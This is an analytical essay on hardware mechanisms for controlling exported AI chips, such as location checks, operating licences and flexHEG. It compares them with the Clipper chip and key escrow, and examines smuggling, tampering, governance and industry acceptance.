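AI systems have become much better at finding software flaws in 2026, which makes the old argument about complexity more pressing. Attackers now need far less skilled labour to search a chip's firmware for flaws. They can also compare an update with the previous version to find the flaw it repairs, then attack owners who have not installed the update. Chip makers can use the same tools before release, so the effect on firmware security depends largely on how thoroughly they search and how quickly owners update.

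Flaws in the circuits themselves are a bigger problem. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues warned that repairing security faults in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes unsafe, the only remedy may be to replace the chip. Even before AI tools were much help, researchers repeatedly broke SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs inside a processor. A chip designed in 2027 and used for five years will have to withstand the tools attackers have in the 2030s.

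AI may help defenders more with small programs than with large ones. Green doubted in 2016 that anyone could properly verify an escrow system, because the engineers who would build it did not know how to prove software correct. AI systems can now write many such proofs. But a proof shows only that a program matches a description of what it should do. That description is short for a location check, where the chip accepts a number, signs it and sends it back. It is much harder to write for a flexHEG, which has to apply changing rules across thousands of chips. These tools therefore strengthen the case for starting with location checks in firmware that vendors can repair, and for keeping shutdown functions out of permanent circuits until designers have tested them against the best AI attackers available.

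## Could a chip's owner defeat the mechanism?

Critics of the Clipper chip asked why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government could tap. Dorothy Denning, who defended the system, conceded in December 1994 that criminals might not use it. But she argued that the market might lead them to, because the government would buy products with key escrow, companies might want spare keys for their own protection, and criminals might accept escrow in order to communicate with everyone else. Stewart Baker, then chief counsel of the NSA, argued in *Wired* the same year that it would be enough if legitimate businesses used key escrow. Elon University's database of early predictions includes excerpts from both articles.

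Cheap, legal alternatives weakened both arguments. The government could not make private buyers use Clipper without a new law, and a buyer who disliked escrow did not have to change suppliers. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone encryption devices by early 1996, in four models, two of which had no Clipper chip. Computer users could download PGP, a strong encryption program, for free. In November 1995 the government drafted rules under which exportable escrow software would not work with any copy that had its escrow disabled, but these rules would not have affected programs that never had escrow.

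The objection that did most to discredit Clipper as a crime-fighting tool, that criminals could use other encryption, is much weaker for AI chips, which can't be downloaded. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of plants that make the most advanced chips at fewer than 20. If Nvidia and its few rivals built a mechanism into every new chip, a smuggler could not easily find equally good chips without it, unless foreign makers supplied them. Some weaker substitutes exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for AI data centres. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips each year.

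### Older chips and rented ones

The simplest way to avoid a mechanism is to use a chip made before it existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Replacing that many with H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

A firmware update could add a location check to many existing chips, but somebody has to install it. A lawful owner might install it to keep the manufacturer's support, but a smuggler wouldn't, so the update would not get onto most of the smuggled chips already in China. Scher and Thiergart also consider fitting a separate security processor and enclosure around existing chips. They allow one to two years for development and another for production and fitting, but the fitters would need to find the chips and get access to them.

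The exempt stock matters less as new chips outnumber it. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, and every new chip has the mechanism from a certain day. Three years later, older chips would supply at most an eighth of the total. But a one-year delay in introducing the mechanism would double the exempt stock. CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for development, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a further four years to deploy on-chip mechanisms widely. If work began in December 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. This timeline is a strong reason to begin with whatever firmware can do.

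Someone who rents chips remotely doesn't need to tamper with them, and a location check cannot detect the rental. The usual remedy is to make cloud providers check each customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among others or go to a country with looser rules.

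### When the attacker owns the chip

Chip security usually protects the owner's secrets from outsiders, but a mechanism that enforces export rules has to withstand attacks by the owner. Blaze needed only a computer and some patience to defeat the mechanism in his Clipper card. The owner of an AI data centre may also have a laboratory and many spare chips. Someone with 10,000 H100s could ruin 50 of them in experiments for $1.5 million, half a percent of the cost of the full set. If the chips were disconnected from any network, the experiments could go on for months without the manufacturer seeing any sign of them.

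How determined the owner is depends on what discovery would cost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* borrows three settings from CNAS:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. Most cloud companies probably belong here.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, as a government might if it were cheating on a treaty.
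- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A buyer of smuggled chips in China, beyond the reach of American inspectors, may well be in this position.

What the hardware must protect depends on the mechanism. Some parts must stay secret, while others can be public as long as the owner cannot alter them.

| Mechanism | What the owner must not copy | What the owner must not alter |
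|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's private key | The connection between the part that signs and the part that computes |
| Compute metering | The chip's private key | The counters and the firmware that reads them |
| Operating licence | Nothing, in designs that store no secret | The authority's public key, the remaining allowance and the lock that stops the chip |
| flexHEG | The guarantee processor's private key | The rules, and the path that data must take through the processor |

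The entry about connections matters for add-on devices because if the signing part came off easily, a smuggler could leave it in Malaysia and send the rest of the machine to China.

Engineers distinguish several degrees of protection. A tamper-proof device would defeat every relevant attacker. A tamper-evident one may not stop an attack, but an inspector can quickly see that one has happened. A tamper-respondent device reacts, for example by erasing its keys. Reacting usually needs electricity, so the chip might have to carry a battery during shipping. Another approach derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure, so the chip can no longer produce the original key if someone cuts the enclosure.

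These defences also have to tolerate heat, vibration and repairs. If each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have about two a week. If every false alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $3 million a year. Petrie and colleagues expect that early flexHEGs may have to compromise on security.

### One key or every key

The damage from one extracted key depends on how many chips share it. Each Clipper chip had its own unit key and a family key shared by all Clipper chips. An attacker with the family key and the chip's secret algorithms could have produced acceptable false LEAFs immediately, instead of searching for each one as Blaze did.

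Scher and Thiergart regard extraction of the private key as the main security problem for location checks. Another device at the approved site could use the key to answer the landmark server while the real chip worked somewhere else. The timing would look right because the device would be nearby. But if every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to extract one for each chip. If extraction took a day per chip, one team would need about 27 years for 10,000 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical attacks on thousands of individual chips as economically implausible even for states.

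A shared key would remove that protection, since extracting it from one chip would compromise the whole product line. A server could create a similar weakness if it accepted a signature from any genuine chip without checking which one had signed. The owner could then use a single extracted key to sign for any number of missing chips. The worst flaw would be one that let software read out the keys without anyone opening the chip, because each further extraction would take almost no effort.

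Unique keys also make it easier to recover from a theft, because servers can reject the stolen key without affecting other chips, whereas rejecting a shared key would cut off every honest owner too. In either case, the authority must first learn that the key was extracted, which a careful smuggler will not disclose.

### What researchers have not solved

Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, give six reasons to doubt the security features in AI chips:

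- **Track record.** Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies.
- **Security practice.** Chip designers seldom hire the best outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's GPUs lack a separate part devoted only to security.
- **Performance.** Stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release.
- **Supply chain.** The party relying on the mechanism may not trust the designer or the factory.
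- **Surroundings.** The chip operates in a building that its possible attacker controls.
- **Repair.** Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuits after production.

The supply-chain problem is most serious for a treaty between the United States and China, because each might suspect the other's chips. It is less serious for American export controls on chips that American companies design. The other five problems apply to both the treaty and the export controls.

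The record includes some successes. Baker and colleagues note that people commonly bypassed the iPhone's software restrictions in the early and mid-2010s, whereas publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Apple had strong commercial reasons to improve its security and many years to do so. However, in 2025 researchers broke hardware protections that remote attestation relies on.

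Several of the open problems that Baker and colleagues list concern hardware. Engineers need a practical way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers. They also need thoroughly tested public designs for secure start-up and tamper protection, which leading chip companies would have to adopt. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that owners could probably circumvent the technical methods until this work makes substantial progress.

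In early 2025, most of these problems were receiving little or no attention. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025. Even the highest total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 470 H100s. Some of the present weakness may therefore reflect neglect more than any deep technical barrier.

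Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each measure would take to design and put in place:

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors identify and count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Ping-based location checks | High | 2–4 years |
| Operating licences in existing firmware | Medium | 1–3 years |
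| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| flexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of these figures are low-confidence estimates. They assume strong political support and an attacker with the resources of a major state, willing to spend billions of dollars. That attacker is why the estimate for location checks is two to four years, even though a rudimentary version already works on the H100. The prototype shows that the chip can answer a ping, but a state may still be able to extract the chip's key.

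Measures that need no new hardware are the quickest to put in place. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, because an inspector who is allowed into the building can rely less on what the chip reports.

### Preventing, detecting or raising the cost

Whether an owner can defeat a mechanism depends on its designers' goal, which might be to prevent diversion, detect it, or make it more expensive.

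| Mechanism | Prevent | Detect | Raise the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | No, the chip still works | Yes, if its key is safe and someone investigates missing replies | Yes |
| Compute metering | No | Partly, because a diverted chip may stop reporting | Slightly |
| Shutdown command | Only if the chip stays connected | No | Slightly |
| Operating licence | It could make a diverted chip useless once the allowance runs out | Partly, because requests for renewal may stop | Yes |
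| flexHEG | It could block forbidden work | Yes, if its rules require location reports | Yes |

Prevention is by far the hardest standard to meet. Even a licence cannot stop a chip from crossing a border, and it makes the chip useless only if the lock withstands an owner who has nothing to lose by attacking it. The locks on existing chips very probably would not withstand an attack by a state.

Detecting tampering requires less of the hardware than preventing it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification, because nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Random inspection makes this realistic. If an owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to 26%, but ten chips add little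 to a large training run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries divert nuclear material. A country might divert some, but it would risk leaving evidence. The comparison suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors better than it suits smuggling. Nobody will let American officials examine the enclosures in a Chinese data centre, so the evidence for export controls has to come from the place the chips left.

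A registry tells inspectors where to go when a chip stops replying. They should do more than ask for a signature, since a replica containing an extracted key could supply one. They could also give the machine a demanding calculation and time the result, which would expose a replica with no working GPU inside. Employees can help by reporting what they know, because moving thousands of chips requires accomplices. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use.

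Detection helps little if the buyer is a shell company that has already disappeared. It is more useful when investigators act quickly or the seller refuses further orders from the people behind the company.

Raising the cost of an attack is the most realistic aim against commercial smugglers. Suppose a smuggled chip earns $10,000 in profit. An attack that costs $15,000 per chip would make smuggling unprofitable, even if it worked every time. But an attack that costs $5 million to develop and $500 per chip to carry out would average only $1,000 per chip over 10,000 chips. Designers should worry most about attacks that are easy to repeat, even if they are hard to discover.

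Partial success is also worth more for chips than it was for wiretaps. Stewart Baker hoped key escrow would cover most legitimate businesses, but it would still have missed the hardest cases, since a suspect who switched to unescrowed encryption could hide an entire conspiracy. Computing capacity depends on the number of working chips, so a mechanism that stops only some of them still reduces it. A state-backed buyer might pay for every attack regardless of profit, but if the mechanism doubled the price of a working smuggled chip, the same budget would buy half as many.

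## Who would control the mechanism, and what would stop its powers from growing?

Critics of Clipper worried that the people authorised to run it might misuse it or find new uses for it. These risks would remain even if no owner could defeat a mechanism and no thief could hijack it.

Clipper's cipher was secret, so a buyer in 1994 had no independent way to check it. Five experts vouched for it, but they had examined it at the government's invitation. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) notes that some critics thought the reviewers were too close to the NSA. The reviewers were probably right about the cipher, since nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed users' data.

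The two escrow agents, NIST and a Treasury office, both belonged to the executive branch, and the Justice Department had an even larger role. Denning and Smid name the department as the system's sponsor, and the FBI, which is part of it, was the first user. The Attorney General, who heads the department, wrote the rules for releasing keys, and department staff would audit whether officials followed them. Congress had passed no law on key escrow, so a later Attorney General could have rewritten those rules, although only legislators could change the wiretap statutes.

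### The case for Clipper's safeguards

Denning and Smid defend the escrow system on the grounds that it divided the work so that nobody could misuse a key alone. Escrow officers watched the chips being programmed and loaded key components into the decryption machine, but they could not program the chips or use the machine to decrypt a call. Other officials kept the family key and never held key components. Staff logged every request for a key, and it took two people to open the escrow agents' logs. A board had to approve changes to the software.

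These were serious safeguards against a corrupt or careless officer, but much weaker ones against an administration that wanted to break the rules, because the same President could replace the head of every agency involved. The main outside check was the judge who authorised the wiretap, but the judge took no part in releasing the key.

Some of the safeguards were also temporary. In the first version, four escrow officers carried the components to the monitoring site, so at least four people outside the investigation knew about each release. The planned automated version would have sent the components electronically and kept the logs by computer. Denning and Smid said they did not assess how effective the safeguards would be.

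### Who would run a chip mechanism?

Chip controls can avoid Clipper's secrecy. The government's access to Clipper-encrypted communications depended on keeping the Skipjack cipher secret. With digitally signed licences, someone who knows exactly how a chip checks a licence still cannot forge one without the private key. A regulator could therefore require a published design without making the mechanism easier to evade, although chip makers may resist for commercial reasons.

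The chip maker always has some control because it signs the firmware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents company control as a protection against government surveillance, since companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they had a problem to report. But the version of the Chip Security Act put before the U.S. Congress in June 2026 would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. The Action Fund's description would be accurate only if Commerce chose not to use these powers.

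Governments can also compel companies to use their keys. Monteiro recounts that the FBI obtained an order forcing an e-mail provider to hand over its private keys, so agents could intercept the traffic of Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA documents. In the 2016 iPhone case, the government wanted Apple to sign the modified software with Apple's own key. It relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that does not mention encryption, and the dispute ended before the courts settled whether the demand was lawful. A court order might therefore override a company's promise never to use a shutdown function.

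A regulator has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a restricted chip, because it answers to elected officials. But an owner who disagreed with its decision would have little recourse. The June 2026 text applies a section of the 2018 export-control law that exempts the Commerce Department from the usual court review of agency decisions. An owner could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but not that its decision was unreasonable. Another section keeps much of the information that companies submit out of public view.

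CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the location checks. This would avoid relying on the chipmaker, which would be tempted to overlook chips that its own customers had diverted. It would do less to restrain the government, because BIS could decertify an operator that resisted it.

Another option is to require several parties to sign. Whether this protects the owner depends on what they are signing. If all five parties must sign a shutdown command, any one of them can prevent an unjustified shutdown, but if all five must sign an operating licence, any one of them can stop the owner's chips by refusing. Requiring any three of the five is a compromise that works for both, since it then takes three parties to shut a chip down or to deny it a licence. The parties also need to be independent, unlike Clipper's two escrow agents, which were both part of the US executive branch.

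| Who is in control | Who could misuse it | Who could detect misuse | The owner's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Managers who favour some customers, or a government that compels them | The owner, from the chip's own records; a regulator that audits the maker | A claim under the sales contract, if the owner bought directly from the maker |
| Regulator | Officials pursuing aims other than export control | Congress, internal inspectors, and owners who compare their records | A request to reconsider, then a court case on narrow grounds |
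| Certified third party | Its staff, or a regulator that threatens its certification | The maker and the regulator, by comparing records | A complaint to the regulator, which may have caused the problem |
| Several signatories | Any party that can block a licence alone, or enough parties acting together | Any signatory that refuses to join in | A request to the other signatories, if they can outvote the one refusing |

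CSET's choice seems the best of these for location checks. A dishonest operator could leak records or make a false report about a chip, but the report would only start an investigation, and an inspector could find the chip where it belonged. Operating licences need stronger protection because an unjustified refusal stops the owner's work before anyone has investigated. A three-of-five rule would be better for licences, with some signatories outside the executive branch.

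### From location to shutdown

Clipper's opponents had some reason to fear that its powers would grow. The government called the system voluntary, but according to Monteiro, the FBI had argued internally that communications it could not access with a warrant were illegal. The FBI had also prepared a memorandum to AT&T citing civil and criminal penalties.

The best evidence for a similar fear about chips is the original Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The bill called for studies of workload checks and of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that these could lead to slowed performance or a kill switch. The warning was fair, because the bill also allowed new mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective"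 that Commerce considered appropriate.

Later drafts narrowed these powers. By August 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) had dropped both items from the study and added the clause on kill switches. It kept the open-ended objective and the duty to require whatever improvements Commerce identified. The June 2026 text removed the objective and made further requirements optional. The drafts are evidence that such powers don't always grow, at least while a bill still needs votes.

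The June text still leaves two ways for the mechanism's powers to grow. Commerce must study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Its first assessment must also look for ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", although the main requirement covers only diversion. A location check cannot detect illegal remote access, so officials would have to monitor customers or their workloads to detect it.

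Supporters also have other uses in mind. IAPS wrote in 2024 that location verification could "unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators". Rehman wants Commerce's location records to be compulsory, partly because they could later help to verify an international AI treaty. Both say so openly, and verifying a treaty might be a very good use of the records. But a company that accepted location checks to stop smuggling would not have agreed to that use.

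How quickly a power could grow depends on what it requires:

| New power | What it requires | Likely warning for owners |
|---|---|---|
| Using location records for another purpose | A decision by whoever holds them | Possibly none |
| Reporting basic workload readings | Software that reads the chip's existing counters | A software update |
| Stopping chips without a licence | New firmware, on chips that already have the right security features | A firmware update |
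| Reliably measuring work across a cluster | New circuits or added guarantee processors | Probably years |
| Locking a chip against a hostile owner | New tamper-resistant hardware | Probably years |
| Adding rules to an installed flexHEG | A signed rule change | An update |

A software update is enough to add location checks, but it may also be enough to add a basic shutdown function. New hardware matters mainly for preventing owners from bypassing these controls.

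Smugglers can skip updates, so a power added only in software would apply mostly to people it was not meant for. Officials might then make updates compulsory or demand stronger hardware, so an ineffective control could lead to a more intrusive one.

Putting flexHEG hardware in place is slow, but the people in charge can then add a rule by sending an update. Buyers would therefore have to judge the most intrusive rule the processor could enforce, as well as the rules in force when they bought it.

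### Could a law prevent this?

The current clause on kill switches is weak protection because it does not ban them, and under a neighbouring clause the Act does not limit Commerce's other enforcement powers. Commerce might therefore try to make a shutdown function a condition of an export licence, and a court would have to decide whether older law allowed it.

A stronger clause would bar the Commerce Department from using any of its export powers to require a shutdown function. Congress could still repeal the clause, but it would have to change the law on the record, and until then companies could refuse such demands.

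However, repeal might not attract much attention. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three chip-export bills to this year's defence bill. If the Chip Security Act becomes law this way, Congress could amend it in any later year with a few lines in another long defence bill.

Technical limits would take longer to undo. If chips have no tamper-resistant lock, a government that changes its mind must wait for a new generation of chips, which gives owners and legislators time to object. But no technical limit is complete, because a maker that signs a chip's firmware can already write an update that disables the chip. The best available protection is a legal ban combined with not building tamper-resistant locks. That would, however, give up the mechanism most likely to work against smugglers, so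 anyone who thinks disablement is essential will not accept it.

### Is there an objection beyond security?

Most modern critics of exceptional access argue that it makes everyone less secure. Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks this argument is sound but incomplete. If added risk were the only objection, critics would have no reason to oppose a safe enough access system, and cryptographers are trying to design one.

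Monteiro tests the point with a hypothetical law that requires every phone to contain a way for the police to unlock it, but also bans the police from buying hacking tools. Those purchases support a market that keeps software flaws secret, so ending them might make phones safer overall. If it did, someone who cared only about risk would have to call the law a gain for privacy, even though every phone would contain an access mechanism. Most people would think that this judgment leaves something out.

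In 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photos bound for its iCloud storage service against known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account reached a set number of matches, initially 30. Three respected cryptographers assessed the system favourably, and Apple argued that it exposed less than scanning everyone's photos on a server. But many of the engineers who had written the earlier reports against exceptional access objected that scanning everyone's private data without suspicion "crosses a red line", and Apple later abandoned the plan.

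The engineers' objection may still have been about security. They also warned that governments might extend the scanning to other material, and Apple could have changed the threshold itself. Both are risks of future misuse. Monteiro would object even if the scanning could never be extended, because Monteiro finds something intrusive in a phone that runs a system treating its own user as an adversary. But Monteiro offers no full theory of what privacy protects, so the argument shows that something besides risk matters, but not how much.

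### What do chip owners and renters have to hide?

A location check also treats the owner as a possible adversary, and it applies to every exported chip whether or not anyone suspects its owner. Some commercial products already treat their owners this way. CNAS (2024) mentions that many video games rely on a security device in the player's own computer. But a player can give up the game, while a company may have no good substitute for its AI chips.

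Still, checking a chip's location reveals less than tracking a phone. A phone's location history shows where its owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, while a chip installed in a rack should show roughly the same location at every check. Transformer notes that the timing method reveals neither the exact location nor the data being processed, and the Action Fund puts its precision at about 50 miles. An exporter applying for a licence already has to name the destination and the user. The check tests whether that information is still true, whereas nobody had to tell the government in advance what they planned to say on a Clipper phone.

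The operator's interest is therefore mostly commercial. A competitor could use a database of locations and users to learn who was buying chips and where, and could learn more from workload reports. The Action Fund points out that Nvidia already promotes tools that monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, which may reveal more than a location check does. That is a good reply to the claim that location checks are unusually invasive, but a weaker defence of sharing data with the government, because operators can use power readings to run their own data centres without sending them to Commerce.

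A location check reveals nothing about the people renting a chip, because the server receives only the chip's identity and response time. Workload reports probably wouldn't expose someone asking a chatbot a question either, because many people's requests share the same chips. A researcher who rents a whole GPU for a week is more exposed, because a report that the chip spent the week training a model would describe one person's work, and the cloud company would know whose.

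The records that Commerce could keep under the Act might also affect renters. They would include each chip's "current end-user", which might mean just the data-centre operator, but if Commerce counted cloud customers as end-users, the records could contain individuals' names. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, so this would affect people who rent American chips in foreign data centres. The usual proposal for controlling remote access is to have cloud providers check customers' identities, which would reveal much more about individual renters than a location check.

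### Safeguards that would answer the old objections

Some complaints about Clipper have practical answers. Publishing the design would answer the complaint about secrecy and let owners see whether the firmware contained a shutdown function. Owners could rely on this only if the maker also published every update and gave them a way to confirm that the code on their chips matched the published version. The circuits would remain harder to check than the firmware.

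Outside testing would answer the complaint about invited experts, as long as the government and the maker did not choose all the testers. Blaze needed the NSA's cards and its permission to publish. A rule could give any qualified researcher the same access, so that it would not depend on the agency's goodwill. Testers should examine the mechanism again after each major update, since a clean result applies only to the version they tested.

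Logs help most when the authority cannot keep them secret. Monteiro describes ARLEAS, a proposed system in which the police cannot decrypt a message until a judge has authorised the interception and a public ledger has recorded it. A chip could similarly ignore any shutdown command that lacked proof of an entry in a public log. The entry could be a fingerprint of the order, so that outsiders could count the orders without reading them and the owner could match an order to its entry. Officials could then no longer shut down a chip in secret, though they could still do it unjustly, just as ARLEAS would not stop a corrupt judge who worked with corrupt police.

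Collecting less data would also help. In one case Monteiro describes, the FBI looked for bank robbers by obtaining phone-tower records covering 149,999 people, then searching for phones that had been near several of the robberies. Researchers later designed a method that would compare such lists while they were encrypted and reveal only the numbers that recurred. Location checks could do something similar without new cryptography. The third party could keep the successful replies, delete them after a few weeks, and send Commerce only the failures.

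An expiry clause would address the fear that an emergency measure will become permanent. The operative provisions of the June 2026 text set no date for the requirements to lapse. Commerce's annual studies of stronger mechanisms would end about five years after the Act became law, but the power to require location checks would continue. Congress could set the checks to expire at the same time, when it would have several years of evidence about whether they had caught smugglers. It could easily renew them through the annual defence bill, though there is a risk that renewal would become routine. Because many chips would outlast the law, an expiry clause should also require makers to release firmware that removes the location-check function.

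None of these safeguards would satisfy someone who objects to the built-in power itself. That objection seems fairly weak for a location check, because the chip keeps working whatever the result. It is much stronger for an operating licence, because even if the authority behaved well, a lawful owner would need continuing permission to use a machine they had already paid for.

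## Why did industry reject key escrow, and will it accept chip controls?

Key escrow depended on telephone and software companies to build it into their products, just as chip controls depend on the few companies that design AI chips. In the 1990s, the US government had no law that could force companies to cooperate, so it tried to make cooperation profitable.

### What the government offered

US law treated encryption as a munition, like rocket launchers. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. Blaze recalls that even offering free encryption software for download required an arms licence. Jarvis and Martin note in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only a weak version of their products, rather than a strong one for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. In April 1993, the government offered to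 let manufacturers freely export strong encryption if it used the Clipper chip.

The AT&T unit that designed the telephone encryptor also made secure telephones for the government, so it had an important customer to please when officials asked it to switch to Clipper. The promised bulk purchase also made the switch less risky. Private buyers had less reason to be interested, because protecting calls between two offices took two devices and cost over $2,000. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encryptors by early 1996. At $1,000 each, they would have brought in $10 million to $15 million, which was tiny for a company of AT&T's size, and Clipper models accounted for only part of that.

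In October 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered an export deal to promote key recovery, in which private companies could hold the spare keys. For two years, companies could export 56-bit encryption after a single government review of each product, provided they committed to building and selling products with key recovery. The existing limit was 40 bits. The extra 16 bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 65,536, so a computer that could search every 40-bit key in two days would need about 360 years for 56-bit keys. Licences lasted six months, and a company that made no progress on key recovery could lose its licence. After two years, companies could export encryption above 40 bits only if it had key recovery.

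Eleven companies, including Apple, HP, IBM and the encryption company RSA, formed a "key-recovery alliance" that month, and it grew to more than fifty members. Gore's office thought it had a "critical mass" of willing companies.

The alliance members' commitment was doubtful. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help, while others just hadn't wanted to refuse a government proposal. Companies could easily join without much conviction because the deal let them export stronger encryption immediately and deliver key recovery later.

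### Why did the policy end?

Jarvis and Martin date the end of the policy to around late 1997. To find out why it ended, they requested 55 interviews between October 2020 and March 2021 with former officials, executives, campaigners and academics. About 30% of those they approached replied, and just over 20% consented. They list 11 interviewees, whom they questioned by video about four possible causes.

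| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge of cryptography | Free programs such as PGP were spreading, and outside experts could criticise escrow | PGP was hard to use, and Denning thought it had "no impact at all" |
| Court challenges to the export rules | A judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech | Appeals were unfinished, and another judge had dismissed a similar case |
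| Opposition in Congress | Members introduced bills to remove most controls on encryption | None of the bills passed, and the interviewees gave Congress little weight |
| Industry's fear of losing foreign sales | Several former officials considered industry's resistance a major factor | One former NSA official saw little influence from industry |

They concluded that the fourth cause was most likely decisive. Companies argued that foreign customers would not buy encryption that the US government could read, and that the United States would lose its lead in a growing market. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. One of these, the Software Publisher's Alliance, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones on the world market in June 1993. The companies' argument became harder to dismiss in 1997, when the European Commission and most other rich countries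 declined to support key escrow.

Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said officials had also heard privacy arguments but found industry's easier to accept. Denning, who had supported Clipper, thought industry had played perhaps the largest part. William Reinsch, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, doubted there was a single cause, but said everyone understood the policy could not work if companies did not want it to.

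### How strong is that evidence?

Eleven people is a small sample, and about four-fifths of those approached did not take part. Those who agreed may have had the most interest in how the story is told. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials might defend their own records and that secrecy laws might limit what they could say. The interviewees were also recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. None had led the FBI, which pressed hardest for the policy, or worked at Microsoft, which supposedly led the campaign against it.

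One strength of the sample is that it included people who weren't industry allies. Four of the eleven had been government officials, and a fifth, Denning, had advised the FBI. An industry lobbyist had an obvious reason to take credit for defeating key escrow, but McConnell and Denning had no such reason to credit industry. Even so, a former official might be more comfortable saying that industry was too powerful than that the policy was a mistake.

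Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the others. He told Jarvis and Martin that the court rulings were the "main driver", along with wider public anger about privacy, and that he had not seen industry as a big influence. McConnell's account of the courts is more persuasive because he was on the committee that advised senior officials. McConnell said the committee's briefings never presented the cases as important to the decision. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the Justice Department may have preferred not to draw attention to the cases.

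In 2003, Pednekar-Magal and Shields gave Congress a larger part, arguing that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have stopped it with a bill to free encryption from most controls. Jarvis and Martin reply that the bill was not certain to pass. But a bill that might pass can still influence a government, and McConnell said industry had been very effective at building support in Congress. Congress may therefore have been one way companies put pressure on the White House, rather than a rival cause of the withdrawal.

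The technical criticism is also hard to separate from industry's campaign. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded campaign group, coordinated Abelson and colleagues' 1997 report on the risks of key recovery. Jarvis and Martin think technical arguments had at most a minor effect. Yet Jim Dempsey, who worked at the centre, told them the report had stopped officials from simply asking for the public's trust. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief counsel, thought privacy groups would probably have lost without Silicon Valley, but that the two together usually win.

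Blaze stressed cost, which was not among the four causes. Cost probably explains the weak demand for Clipper telephones better than it explains the end of the whole policy, since companies also resisted key recovery, which could work in software. Key recovery would have had running costs too, but McConnell remembered companies arguing mainly about lost sales abroad.

Industry's resistance was therefore probably necessary to end the policy, though perhaps not sufficient. The interviews do not show that foreign customers would have refused escrowed products, as the companies argued. Dempsey said this argument became almost impossible to dislodge "whether that argument was true or not". Baker said nobody had examined it closely. He thought American companies might have made escrow acceptable abroad by keeping each country's keys in that country, under the control of its own courts, but no company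 wanted to try. Baker also said that nobody relies on the NSA for market studies, so officials had little chance of winning a dispute about the market.

### Nvidia's change of position

In 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after sale, according to Reuters. By December, it had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional update that would use the GPU's built-in security features and measure a time delay, much as the ping method does.

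Nvidia presented the software, later called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a tool for running data centres. Customers could use it to find overheated or failing GPUs, check that their machines had consistent settings, and see how busy each one was. The GPU systems would send these measurements to an outside cloud service. Nvidia stressed that the service was optional and that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

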